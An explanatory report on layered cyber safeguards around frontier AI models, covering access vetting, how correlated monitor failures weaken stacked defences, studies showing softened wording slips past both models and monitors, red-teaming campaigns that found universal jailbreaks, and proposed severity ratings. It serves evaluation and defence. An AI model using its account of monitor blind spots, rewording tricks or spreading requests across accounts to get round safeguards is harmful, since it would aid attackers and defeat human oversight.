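Even if no one ever steals an account, vetting gives a few companies a say in who can use the best tools to defend themselves. A large bank can document its security staff and systems, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may find that much harder, even though a flaw in her program could affect more people than a flaw in the bank's systems.

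The Vanguard USA, drawing on TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers think the limits on Daybreak Blue, the middle tier, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI's own figures partly support this complaint, because a Blue customer gets almost no more help with advanced requests than the public does. How much that matters depends on whether defenders need such help.

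OpenAI thinks most defenders don't need help developing exploits, and it reserves that capability for specialists. It considers Blue sufficient for finding flaws, reviewing code, responding to incidents and checking patches. That view is plausible for a company that mainly needs to install updates promptly and notice intruders.

It is less convincing for people who have to prioritize fixes. In OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. Maintainers with limited time would want to know which ones those were so they could fix them first. In Firefox, the model showed that 30 known problems were more dangerous than people had thought. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, a security firm that had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said that model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved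 after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI published that testimonial, so it isn't an independent assessment, but it describes a benefit that Blue customers would miss.

The developers' best reply is that defenders can benefit from a model without access to it. When Mozilla fixes a flaw that GPT-6 Cyber found, everyone who updates Firefox is safer, including people whom OpenAI would never approve for Daybreak Red. An OpenAI researcher told reporters that the company now devotes a significant amount of its computing power to finding and fixing flaws in open-source software for free. Such work helps less with software that only one hospital or water company uses, because outsiders are unlikely to examine it.

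Money is another barrier. OpenAI has promised a $1 billion programme to subsidize access for government agencies and providers of essential services with limited resources, but the subsidy can't help organizations that OpenAI turns down.

OpenAI also argues that it keeps most cyber capabilities widely available. When it released GPT-5.6, it said the model seemed better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access would help defenders more than attackers. That reasoning supports broad access for ordinary security work and narrower access to models trained to exploit flaws. It also implies that access may shrink as general-purpose models get better at attacking, which would make OpenAI's decisions about individual applicants matter more.

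Governments have also become involved in some of these decisions. According to The Next Web, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in June, before its wider release. Elected governments are more accountable to the public than companies are, and they may know which organizations run vital services. But a government has its own interests in cyber operations and little reason to prioritize another country's hospitals.

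A company could make its decisions about access easier to judge without revealing how its monitors work. It could publish the criteria for each access tier, the share of applicants it rejects and the usual wait for a decision, and let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company. A volunteer software maintainer could then find out whether she had any chance of being accepted.

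## Do the layers make up for one another's failures?

Every safeguard described so far misses some dangerous requests. OpenAI still expects them to work in combination, because a severe cyberattack takes many successful steps and an attacker has to get past the safeguards repeatedly.

### An attack as a chain of steps

OpenAI made this argument when it released GPT-5.6, and it designed its safeguards to put barriers throughout the steps of an attack. An attacker might persuade the model to find a flaw in a firm's mail server, but would still need a working exploit, a route to the firm's other machines and a way to do damage before anyone reacts. If the safeguards stop any one of these steps, the attack fails.

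Even weak barriers can matter a lot in a long chain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol finished it in seven of ten attempts. Suppose safeguards had blocked each step with a probability of only 5%, and that one block ended the attempt. Sol's chance of finishing would have dropped from 70% to about 14%:

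0.7 × 0.95³² ≈ 0.14

This calculation makes the chain look stronger than it is, because it takes four things for granted.

- **The harm needs many steps.** An attacker who already has everything except one exploit needs only one successful request.
- **The attacker needs the model for most of them.** A skilled group can do some steps by hand or with an open-weight model, and OpenAI's barriers don't affect those steps.
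- **A blocked attacker can't just try again.** Account enforcement limits retries, but new accounts allow more of them.
- **Getting past one barrier doesn't help with the next.** A universal jailbreak could defeat the safeguards at every step for the price of one discovery.

The last assumption also applies within a single step, where a request has to get past the model's refusals and several monitors. OpenAI describes its stack as "more than the sum of its parts". That claim depends largely on whether one layer catches what another misses.

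### Multiplying the misses

Suppose two layers each miss 20% of dangerous requests. If their misses are unrelated, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of those requests get past both. A third such layer would lower this to 0.8%.

If the layers tend to miss the same requests, the total is higher. For two layers with the same miss rate *p*,

chance that both miss = *p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the layers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the layers always miss the same requests. With *p* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, the chance that both layers miss a request is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times the 4% for unrelated misses.

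The formula follows from scoring each layer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the chance of a joint miss. The average of a product equals the product of the averages, *p*², plus the covariance. The covariance is *r* times the two standard deviations, each of which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general version for layers with different miss rates:

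*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

| Each layer misses | Both miss, *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 4% | 5.6% | 12% | 20% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.73% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.51% | 1% |

Correlation between the layers' failures increases the combined miss rate proportionally more when each layer is good. Two layers that each miss 1% of dangerous requests would together miss one in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but with a correlation of 0.5 they miss about fifty times as many.

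A correlated layer can still be worth having. In the 20% example, the second layer catches 40% of what the first one missed, rather than the 80% it catches on its own.

Layers can fail together even if they have nothing in common. Suppose 80% of dangerous requests are plain and 20% are cleverly disguised, and that each layer misses 5% of the plain ones and 80% of the disguised ones. Each layer then misses 20% overall. Even if the misses are unrelated within each group, both layers miss

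0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13%

This is a correlation of about 0.56, and it arises only because the same requests are hard for both layers. Having different teams build the layers wouldn't remove it.

The prompt and response checks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 monitor seem to overlap even more. If a flag from either check counts as a catch, their recall figures imply a correlation of about 0.8.

### Do monitors catch what the model answers?

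A monitor adds little immediate protection by flagging a request that the model would refuse anyway. Karne (2026) therefore measured how well monitors catch the harmful requests that a model answers (*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*).

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, all asking for the same thing. Karne gave each version eight times to Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

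Gemma refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful despite the softer wording.

Karne then tested seven monitors on the same requests: four that used the text and three that used Gemma's activations. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary harmless prompts. The table shows results for the indirect versions, except in the last column, which covers the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were softened. The correlations, calculated from Karne's percentages, measure how closely a monitor's misses match Gemma's failures to refuse.

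| Monitor | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught | Correlation with the model's failures | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (text) | 63% | 55% | 0.1 | 153 |
| WildGuard (text) | 63% | 47% | 0.2 | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 55% | 26% | 0.3 | 245 |
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 26% | 4% | 0.3 | 321 |
| Latent Guard (activations) | 66% | 24% | 0.4 | 261 |
| Linear probe (activations) | 67% | 21% | 0.5 | 270 |
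| Attention probe (activations) | 71% | 22% | 0.5 | 259 |

Every monitor was more likely to catch a request that Gemma refused than one Gemma answered, by a factor of between 1.1 and 6.4.

The activation monitors have the highest correlations. They use the model's internal states, but Gemma's refusals depend on those states too, so the monitors complement the refusals less than one might expect. Karne found that the activation pattern that normally indicates harm weakened as the wording softened, and was weakest for the requests Gemma answered. A probe trained on that pattern will tend to miss the harmful requests that the model answers.

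The text monitors also rely on blunt wording. Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations on indirect requests towards those that blunt requests produce, without changing the text. The share of requests it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A shift calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so the monitor was responding much more to directness than to harm.

### Why adding monitors barely helped

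Adding a second monitor helped very little in Karne's tests when compared at the same false-alarm rate. Karne tried all 21 pairs of monitors, blocking a request if either one flagged it. The best pair missed 108 of the 344 softened requests, while the best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. When Karne let gpt-oss-safeguard flag 1.8% of harmless prompts on its own, it missed 116, only 8 more than the pair.

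With a 1% limit on false alarms, no pair of this kind beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' scores helped only one pair, which missed 133. A stack of all seven missed 184, more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, because each monitor had to be less sensitive to keep total false alarms down.

Stacking failed more because most of the monitors were weak on these requests than because their misses overlapped. Fifteen of the 21 pairs of monitors missed requests together more often than they would have if their misses were unrelated, but the excess was small. The worst pair missed 203 of the 344 requests together, when unrelated misses would have given 180. Karne had already selected requests that were hard in the same way, which removes much of the correlation that shared difficulty would otherwise cause. The overlap between the monitors and the model is more important.

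These results come from open models and general harms, and they don't measure a deployed set of cyber safeguards. Only 37 of the 647 requests concerned cybersecurity. Among those, the four text monitors together caught refused requests only about 1.2 times as often as answered ones, and WildGuard caught answered requests slightly more often than refused ones. The test also used single messages, and the monitors checked only the request. OpenAI's monitors also check the model's answers and tool calls, which could make a large difference because a politely worded request can still produce an answer that contains an obvious exploit.

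### Retraining a monitor on softer wording

Karne also tried to fix the problem by retraining Qwen3Guard. The training set contained 450 of the harmful requests, and the test set contained the other 197. The table shows how many of the answered indirect requests each version caught, and how often it flagged two kinds of harmless request.

| Training | Answered requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged |
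|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing verdicts on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

Training the monitor on all three wordings of the harmful requests nearly eliminated the misses. But indirect wording appeared only in the harmful training examples, so the monitor learned to treat indirectness itself as a sign of danger. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings mostly corrected this.

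The remaining problem is false alarms on harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" The last version in the table halved these false alarms but still raised about twelve times as many as the original monitor. It was also 13 percentage points worse than the previous version at catching harmful requests phrased persuasively. This trade-off would be especially awkward in cybersecurity, where defenders routinely write about exploits, payloads and attacks.

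Adding more difficult harmless examples didn't reliably help. When Karne added 1,350 from an existing test of needless refusals, the monitor lost its gains on unfamiliar test sets. Those examples were indirect, sensitive-sounding and labelled safe, so the monitor probably learned to treat a style that many jailbreaks use as safe.

### When an attacker faces the assembled stack

Karne's requests were ordinary rewordings, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed tested layers against automated attackers that adapted to each safeguard. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, and tested them with 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included text filters, two activation probes, an added instruction to refuse and a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify dangerous text.

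The researchers first attacked each safeguard separately and checked whether the same requests succeeded. The correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair was clearly above that, so the correlations are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses. The difficulty of each request accounted for about 71% of the correlation, much as in the example with plain and disguised requests.

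The experiment can't show whether a weakness in a particular pair of safeguards caused the layers' failures to overlap, but this doesn't mean that the layers failed independently. For someone who wants to know how much protection the stack gives, the overlap matters more than its cause.

The researchers also attacked a stack of six safeguards as a whole, without the guard model. The results show how badly separate scores can mislead:

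| Estimate for the six-layer stack | Requests on which the attack succeeds |
|---|---:|
| Multiplying the six separate success rates | 14% |
| Counting requests that beat every safeguard separately | 47% |
| Attacking the assembled stack | 57% |
| Strongest of the six safeguards alone | 65% |

The 14% comes from multiplying the published rates. It is much too low, partly because each rate includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying them counts the same refusals six times. The 47% allows for overlap but still assumes that the layers behave the same way together as they do alone. In practice, some safeguards change the prompt or the answer that later ones work with.

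Adding layers improved on the strongest single layer by only about eight percentage points. Four two-layer stacks did no better than the stronger of their two layers. Four of the seven safeguards hardly ever changed the outcome for prompts the attacker wrote, so counting them as layers greatly overstated the stack's depth.

The guard model alone blocked almost as many attacks as the full stack of seven layers, letting through 3% compared with the stack's 2%. But on its own it let through 19% of attacks from a different automated attacker that used about a thirtieth of the search effort. A layer that looks strong enough to make up for the others' failures may be strong against only one kind of attack.

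The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 60 that at least one safeguard refused when each ran alone. Any layer can stop a request, so each added layer can block harmless requests as well as attacks. A company that counts only the attacks its extra layers catch will therefore underestimate how much they hinder defenders.

Vicuna is small and old, and six of the seven safeguards were weak against this attacker, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to a modern commercial stack. But the problem with adding up separate scores should still arise wherever layers change one another's input or share hard cases.

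### Layers that use different information

The layers' failures should be less correlated if the layers can fail for different reasons. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides some evidence from systems that check an AI agent's actions before they run. The test used 1,119 written examples of actions, 560 of which should be blocked. A set of 174 fixed rules searched each example for dangerous patterns, and several language models judged the same text.

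Two language models each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were unrelated. By the formula above, that is a correlation of about 0.43. The fixed rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those models both missed only 1.3%, close to the expected 1.4%. Using language models from different companies made little difference, so varying the method seems to matter more than varying the supplier.

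Improving one layer didn't always improve the stack. Yang added rules about cloud services that cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that a stack of three language models had missed.

The near-independence of the rules' and language models' failures is encouraging but not firmly established. Yang's statistical test couldn't confirm it, and no attacker was trying to defeat both layers at once. On an unfamiliar set of actions, the rules alone missed 52.9% of the dangerous ones, so they wouldn't be much use even if their failures were fully independent.

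The rules and the language models still used the same text. The layers in OpenAI's stack draw on a wider range of information:

| Layer | Information it uses | How it can fail along with others |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The conversation | Harmless-looking wording also misleads the monitors |
| Text monitor | The conversation, including answers and tool calls | It misses the same disguise as the model |
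| Activation classifier | The model's internal states | A disguise changes the internal states on which refusals also depend |
| Account review | Activity over days or weeks | The monitors never flag the account, so no review begins |
| Identity check | Facts about the user from outside the conversation | A thief takes over a trusted account that already has fewer restrictions |

Suppose an attacker disguises a request for an exploit as a classroom exercise. The disguise may mislead both the model and the text monitor because both depend on the wording. It doesn't hide that the same account has asked for a dozen exploits this week, or that its owner doesn't work for the company whose software she is studying. She would have to spread her requests over several accounts to hide the pattern, and use a false or stolen identity to pass an identity check. Because each of these takes separate work,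 account history and identity should add more protection than another monitor that uses the same text.

The way the layers connect can undo some of this advantage. OpenAI's account reviews often begin with a monitor's flag, so an attacker who disguises a request well enough to avoid the flag can also avoid the review. Threat investigators can find the same account more independently by starting from the attacker's known servers. Identity checks apply mainly to people who want more access, so they don't add a barrier for an attacker who stays on an ordinary account. For approved users, they partly replace the other safeguards.

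Karne, Alotaibi and Ahmed, and Yang all tested layers that examine the content of a request, an answer or an action. None of them tested layers that check account history or identity. It is plausible that those layers fail for different reasons than content layers do, but these studies did not measure it.

### Stopping an attack or discovering it later

The calculations so far count a flagged request as stopped. That is correct if a refusal or block keeps the answer from reaching the user, but not if a monitor only alerts someone who may act hours later.

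A layer's apparent value can depend heavily on whether referrals to a human reviewer count as catches. In Yang's results, one language model often referred dangerous actions to a reviewer instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure is right only if a reviewer is available and the action waits for the decision.

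How much harm a delay allows depends on how fast the attack moves. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, the eighth step raises an alarm, and staff need six hours to understand the alarm and cut off access. The attacker can still finish if the remaining 24 steps take less than six hours.

| Time per step | Steps completed during the six hours | Where the attack stands when staff act |
|---:|---:|---|
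| 2 hours | 3 | Step 11 of 32 |
| 30 minutes | 12 | Step 20 of 32 |
| 10 minutes | 24 | Finished two hours earlier |

The same alarm and staff stop the two slower attacks but not the fastest. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why late detection is less valuable against AI agents. If an agent works faster than a human attacker, defenders have less time to respond, even if their monitors are just as accurate.

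Delay also weakens the multiplication argument. Suppose the model and its monitors let through 20% of dangerous requests, and a later review independently recognizes 80% of those. If the review always came in time to prevent harm, 4% of all dangerous requests would succeed. If it came in time for only half of the requests it recognizes, it would stop 40% of those that got through, and 12% would succeed. Two layers that each miss 20% would also let 12% through if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

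Some steps are also much harder to undo than others. Staff may stop an attack by closing the attacker's account while she is still mapping a network, but once the model has given her a working exploit, she can use it without the model. A block is therefore most useful just before the model provides something that works on its own.

Some delay is unavoidable, though, because a campaign split across several conversations looks harmless until enough of it has appeared.

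Bengio and colleagues arrange safeguards by when they act: during training, during deployment and in later monitoring. They add a final layer outside the AI company, which is society's ability to resist, recover from and adapt to harm. For a cyberattack, this would include the target's own security staff, its backups and a quick way to install fixes. These defences still work when every safeguard around the model has failed, and an early warning from the AI company can make them more effective.

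Late detection can also protect the next target. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, changes its safeguards and tests them again. The attacker may keep what she has obtained, but she and anyone who copies her method should then find the jailbreak harder to use.

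## How are the layers tested, and what have the tests found?

OpenAI can fix a jailbreak only after someone has found it, so its staff and outside testers attack the safeguards before each release. Their results depend heavily on which safeguards they attack, how much time they have and how skilled they are.

### What each kind of test can show

The simplest test runs a safeguard on examples that people have already labelled as dangerous or harmless. The recall and precision figures for monitors come from tests like this. The labels let a developer count both misses and needless blocks, and reusing the same examples lets them compare versions. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model scored 0.928 on cyber requests drawn from real use, down from 0.964 for GPT-5.4. A decline that small would be hard to notice without a fixed test. But these tests don't measure how well a safeguard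 works against an attacker who tries something else after being blocked.

Red-teamers try a different approach when an attack fails. If they attack one layer by itself, the developer learns where that layer is weak but not how much harm would follow, because another layer might stop the same attack. The number of weaknesses they find isn't a failure rate, since it depends on how long and how well they searched.

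Red-teaming the whole stack comes closest to a real attack, because an attempt succeeds only if it gets past the model and all its monitors. A successful attempt is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed one is much weaker evidence of safety, since other testers might have succeeded with more time. Even these tests don't seem to cover account enforcement. OpenAI doesn't describe banning testers during any of them, and a banned tester couldn't continue.

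### Two campaigns against one monitor

Before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had red-teamers spend 3,526 hours attacking the safety reasoner, the language model in the second tier of its monitor. They worked in December 2025 and January 2026 with slightly older models. The reasoner blocked whatever it classified as high-risk dual use or a harmful action.

In the first campaign, the testers looked for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI gave them six forbidden requests and asked for a single way of prompting that would work on all of them. In 1,375 hours they made 21 submissions. Six were complete universal jailbreaks, or one for every 229 hours of work, and 14 were partial, working on at least four of the six requests. Six requests are a small sample, though, so a jailbreak that worked on all of them might still fail on many others.

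In the second campaign, red-teamers looked for cases where the reasoner should have blocked something under OpenAI's policy and didn't. They spent 2,151 hours and filed 279 reports. OpenAI accepted a report only if two expert labellers agreed with it, which left 132 confirmed misses, or about one for every 16 hours. Recall can't be calculated from these results because OpenAI doesn't report how many dangerous requests the reasoner blocked during the campaign.

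OpenAI concluded that the reasoner still needed hardening against attack, and gained a new set of difficult labelled cases for testing it. But OpenAI didn't wait to repair the universal jailbreaks before releasing the model, partly because other safeguards were in place. It also changed the reasoner's settings several times during the campaigns and later revised the policy, so the counts don't exactly reflect the version it released.

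### What a success rate "within 200 tries" means

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GPT-5.3-Codex with the reasoner switched on. In about ten hours of manual work, its testers developed a universal jailbreak that needed only one user message. The jailbreak achieved a pass@200 of 0.778 on a set of forbidden cyber requests supplied by OpenAI.

Pass@200 is the share of requests for which at least one of 200 tries succeeds. The jailbreak therefore eventually worked on 77.8% of the requests, but this figure doesn't show how many tries it usually needed. Two very different jailbreaks could get the same score:

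- One has a 0.75% chance of success on every try, whatever the request. Its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9925²⁰⁰ ≈ 78%, but after ten tries it is only about 7%.
- Another works immediately on 77.8% of requests and never works on the rest.

An attacker with the first jailbreak has to keep trying, and each time the monitor blocks her, it can add a flag to her account. Suppose, as in the earlier ban example, that 20% of her tries raise a flag and the third flag gets her banned. Her chance of success on a given request then falls from 78% to about 11%. With the second jailbreak she would seldom need to retry, so she might collect few flags, and a ban would do much less to stop her.

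UK AISI's result doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth. Neither that test nor OpenAI's two campaigns measured account enforcement; they measured whether the reasoner would block an exchange. OpenAI's strike system acts on an account's record over a longer period, so testing it would require running a campaign from ordinary accounts and counting how many were lost to enforcement. Publishing the success rate after one, ten and 50 tries, as well as after 200, would be an easy improvement.

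The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, also had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI describes CAISI's work as a test of what the model could do. CAISI's experts used the model to find previously unknown bugs in open-source and commercial software, and the model was still producing new results after 50 million tokens. This helps show why the safeguards matter, but not whether they work.

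### GPT-5.5: a repair that nobody outside could check

In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI reports that the jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer sessions where the model worked as an agent. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the same result, based on UK AISI's account.

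OpenAI then made several changes to the stack. UK AISI couldn't confirm that they worked, because the version it received for the retest had a configuration problem. OpenAI separately reports that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external red-teaming campaigns. OpenAI had used those jailbreaks to help adjust the safeguards, so blocking them is a necessary check on the repairs but much weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop new attacks.

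### GPT-5.6: letting programs search

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The search used more than 700,000 "A100-equivalent" GPU hours, equal to about 80 years of computing on a single Nvidia A100, a chip used for AI.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of practical cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls each. The test measures whether an attacker can get useful work out of the model, not just how often the model fails to refuse.

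| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after repairs | 0% |

The first two rows show that this jailbreak hardly reduced the quality of the model's work, so OpenAI couldn't rely on jailbroken answers being worse. The safeguards greatly reduced the success rate, even before the repairs.

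Long tasks make safeguards look strong, however, because small barriers add up, as in the earlier example of a 32-step attack. If one block ends a task of 200 calls, safeguards that stopped just 1% of calls would lower the success rate from 83% to about 11%:

0.83 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.11

If the safeguards stopped only 5% of calls, almost no task would succeed. A score of 0% on CyberGym is therefore good evidence that this jailbreak doesn't work for long attacks, but an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer could still have a good chance of getting it.

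OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks for much the same reason. It expects serious help with a cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of turns, and thinks that needing a separate jailbreak for each turn would make the attack far more expensive and worsen the model's work.

People at four private red-teaming organizations also tested GPT-5.6. They began on 3 June and had more than a month. OpenAI gave them an interface that behaved like the real product and let them see the safety reasoner's written reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked, information that real attackers wouldn't have. OpenAI reports that it addressed everything these organizations found before it published the system card on 9 July.

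UK AISI had similar access and also knew the exact wording of the policy. It found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long agent tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but after seeing several rounds of these repairs, UK AISI still expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

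### GPT-6 Astra: fewer breaks, under a narrower definition

OpenAI first tested Astra with previously reported cyber jailbreaks, none of which produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. It then tried systematic variations on established attacks, which didn't produce one either. The variations are a useful check on the repairs, because a safeguard that blocked only the old attacks would probably fail on close variants.

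OpenAI's searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added further safeguards in response. One part of this search used an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, not counting the computing used by the attacking programs. The figure therefore can't be compared with the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6, especially as OpenAI's newer attackers find more with the same amount of computing.

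Four private organizations tested Astra too and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that the policy forbids and leave the model able to do the relevant work. For cybersecurity, OpenAI judged that ability using ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, which might miss a jailbreak that helped an intruder with another part of an attack, such as moving through a network unseen.

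The result is encouraging because these organizations had worked with OpenAI over several releases and could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. But OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they spent, and finding no break is stronger evidence after a longer search. If a break took 333 hours to find on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. So 1,000 hours without a break would suggest that one takes at least about 333 hours on average, while 100 hours would suggest an average of only at least about 33.

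OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing also doesn't mention a round by UK AISI, which had broken each of the three earlier stacks. Such a round would have allowed the clearest comparison with GPT-5.6.

### Comparing companies on the same attacks

OpenAI's tests can't show how its safeguards compare with those of other developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from four companies with the same set of attacks. The researchers work with FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit.

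The researchers collected 67 elements of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which people can combine in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. They also wrote 360 forbidden requests covering five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They removed weak combinations in two quick screening rounds and tested only the promising ones on all 360 requests.

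Three automated graders scored every answer for compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June 2026 and the other three models in the table in the week of 13 July.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
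|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

Nearly half of the expert's combinations worked on Gemini and more than three quarters worked on Grok, although the expert hadn't designed them for any particular model. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also resisted all 1,500. An attacker whom Claude or GPT refuses could therefore easily switch to another leading model, which limits how much one company's safeguards can achieve.

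The totals cover all five areas, so they don't rank the companies on cybersecurity alone or show whether Google's cyber probes failed. A newer model isn't always safer. The ten biological jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3 were gone in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, in each of the other areas.

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 11.4% of those on cyber requests, but had wrongly reported a success in only 2.3% of the failed attempts. A cyber jailbreak would therefore have to work on roughly 85% of the requests to score 75%.

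### A minimum standard and its limits

Timm and colleagues propose, as a minimum standard, that a model's safeguards should keep any known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds they tested from working reliably for weapons or cyberattacks. They deliberately set the standard low enough for developers to meet with defences that others have already described publicly and deployed. They recommend separate monitors for a model's inputs, reasoning, outputs and internal states, and tests that combine several attack techniques.

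Failing this standard is much more informative than passing it. GPT-5.6 Sol passed within days of its general release, even though UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before that. OpenAI had worked to block those jailbreaks by then, but UK AISI's methods also differed from the leaderboard's. UK AISI's experts could study how the safeguards responded and revise their attacks. The leaderboard used short chats instead of long agent tasks, and it excluded attacks that adapt to the model because running them on so many requests would cost too much.

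Even among the attacks the test included, there could be universal jailbreaks that it missed. If 0.3% of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. Among 100 million combinations, 0.3% is 300,000. The expert's failures make a share that high less plausible, but they cover only the attacks one person chose to try.

### How long does it take to break in, and for whom?

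The time testers take to break a model's safeguards roughly indicates the effort an attacker would need, but it can vary widely between testing campaigns. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it averaged 229 hours in OpenAI's campaign and was about ten hours at UK AISI. Testers' skill probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI noticed that the more skilled groups in its campaign found universal jailbreaks sooner, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none. The 229-hour average combines both kinds of group, so it may not be typical of either.

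The averages are most useful for judging attackers who resemble the testers. A criminal with little experience might give up after a week, so safeguards that experts can break in six hours could still stop him. A foreign intelligence service can hire people as good as UK AISI's testers. Unlike those testers, they wouldn't see the monitor's reasoning, so they would probably need longer, but they could spend months trying.

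UK AISI's times are not a reliable measure of whether the safeguards improved between releases. The times were ten hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, six for GPT-5.5 and "within hours" for GPT-5.6, but the testers gained experience, had more inside information by the last test, and didn't attack the same requests or demand the same kind of success each time. A fairer comparison would give equally skilled testers the same access and goals for each release, and report how long each team took, including the teams that failed.

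If someone posts a working jailbreak on a forum, others can use it within minutes, however long it took to find. The time to the first break therefore matters most when the finder keeps the jailbreak secret, while for one that spreads, the developer's speed in noticing and fixing it matters more.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Counting jailbreaks gives equal weight to a prompt that produces a slightly too detailed explanation and one that lets an agent develop exploits all day. Anthropic points out that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe the difference, and has published a draft rating system for others to criticize. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic released the draft when it brought Claude Fable 5 back after a short suspension caused by export controls. The draft follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System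 (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing the system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. They would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what the attacker could already do?
- How wide a range of tasks does it unlock?
- How easily can someone turn it into an actual attack?
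- How easily can others discover it?

The four scores add up to a rating, with CJS-4 as the critical level. SecurityBrief UK's example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks. A harmless example of a database attack that appears in common tutorials is at the other end of the scale. Reviewers can raise a rating if the total seems to understate the danger, for instance because a jailbreak helped find an obscure flaw in widely used software.

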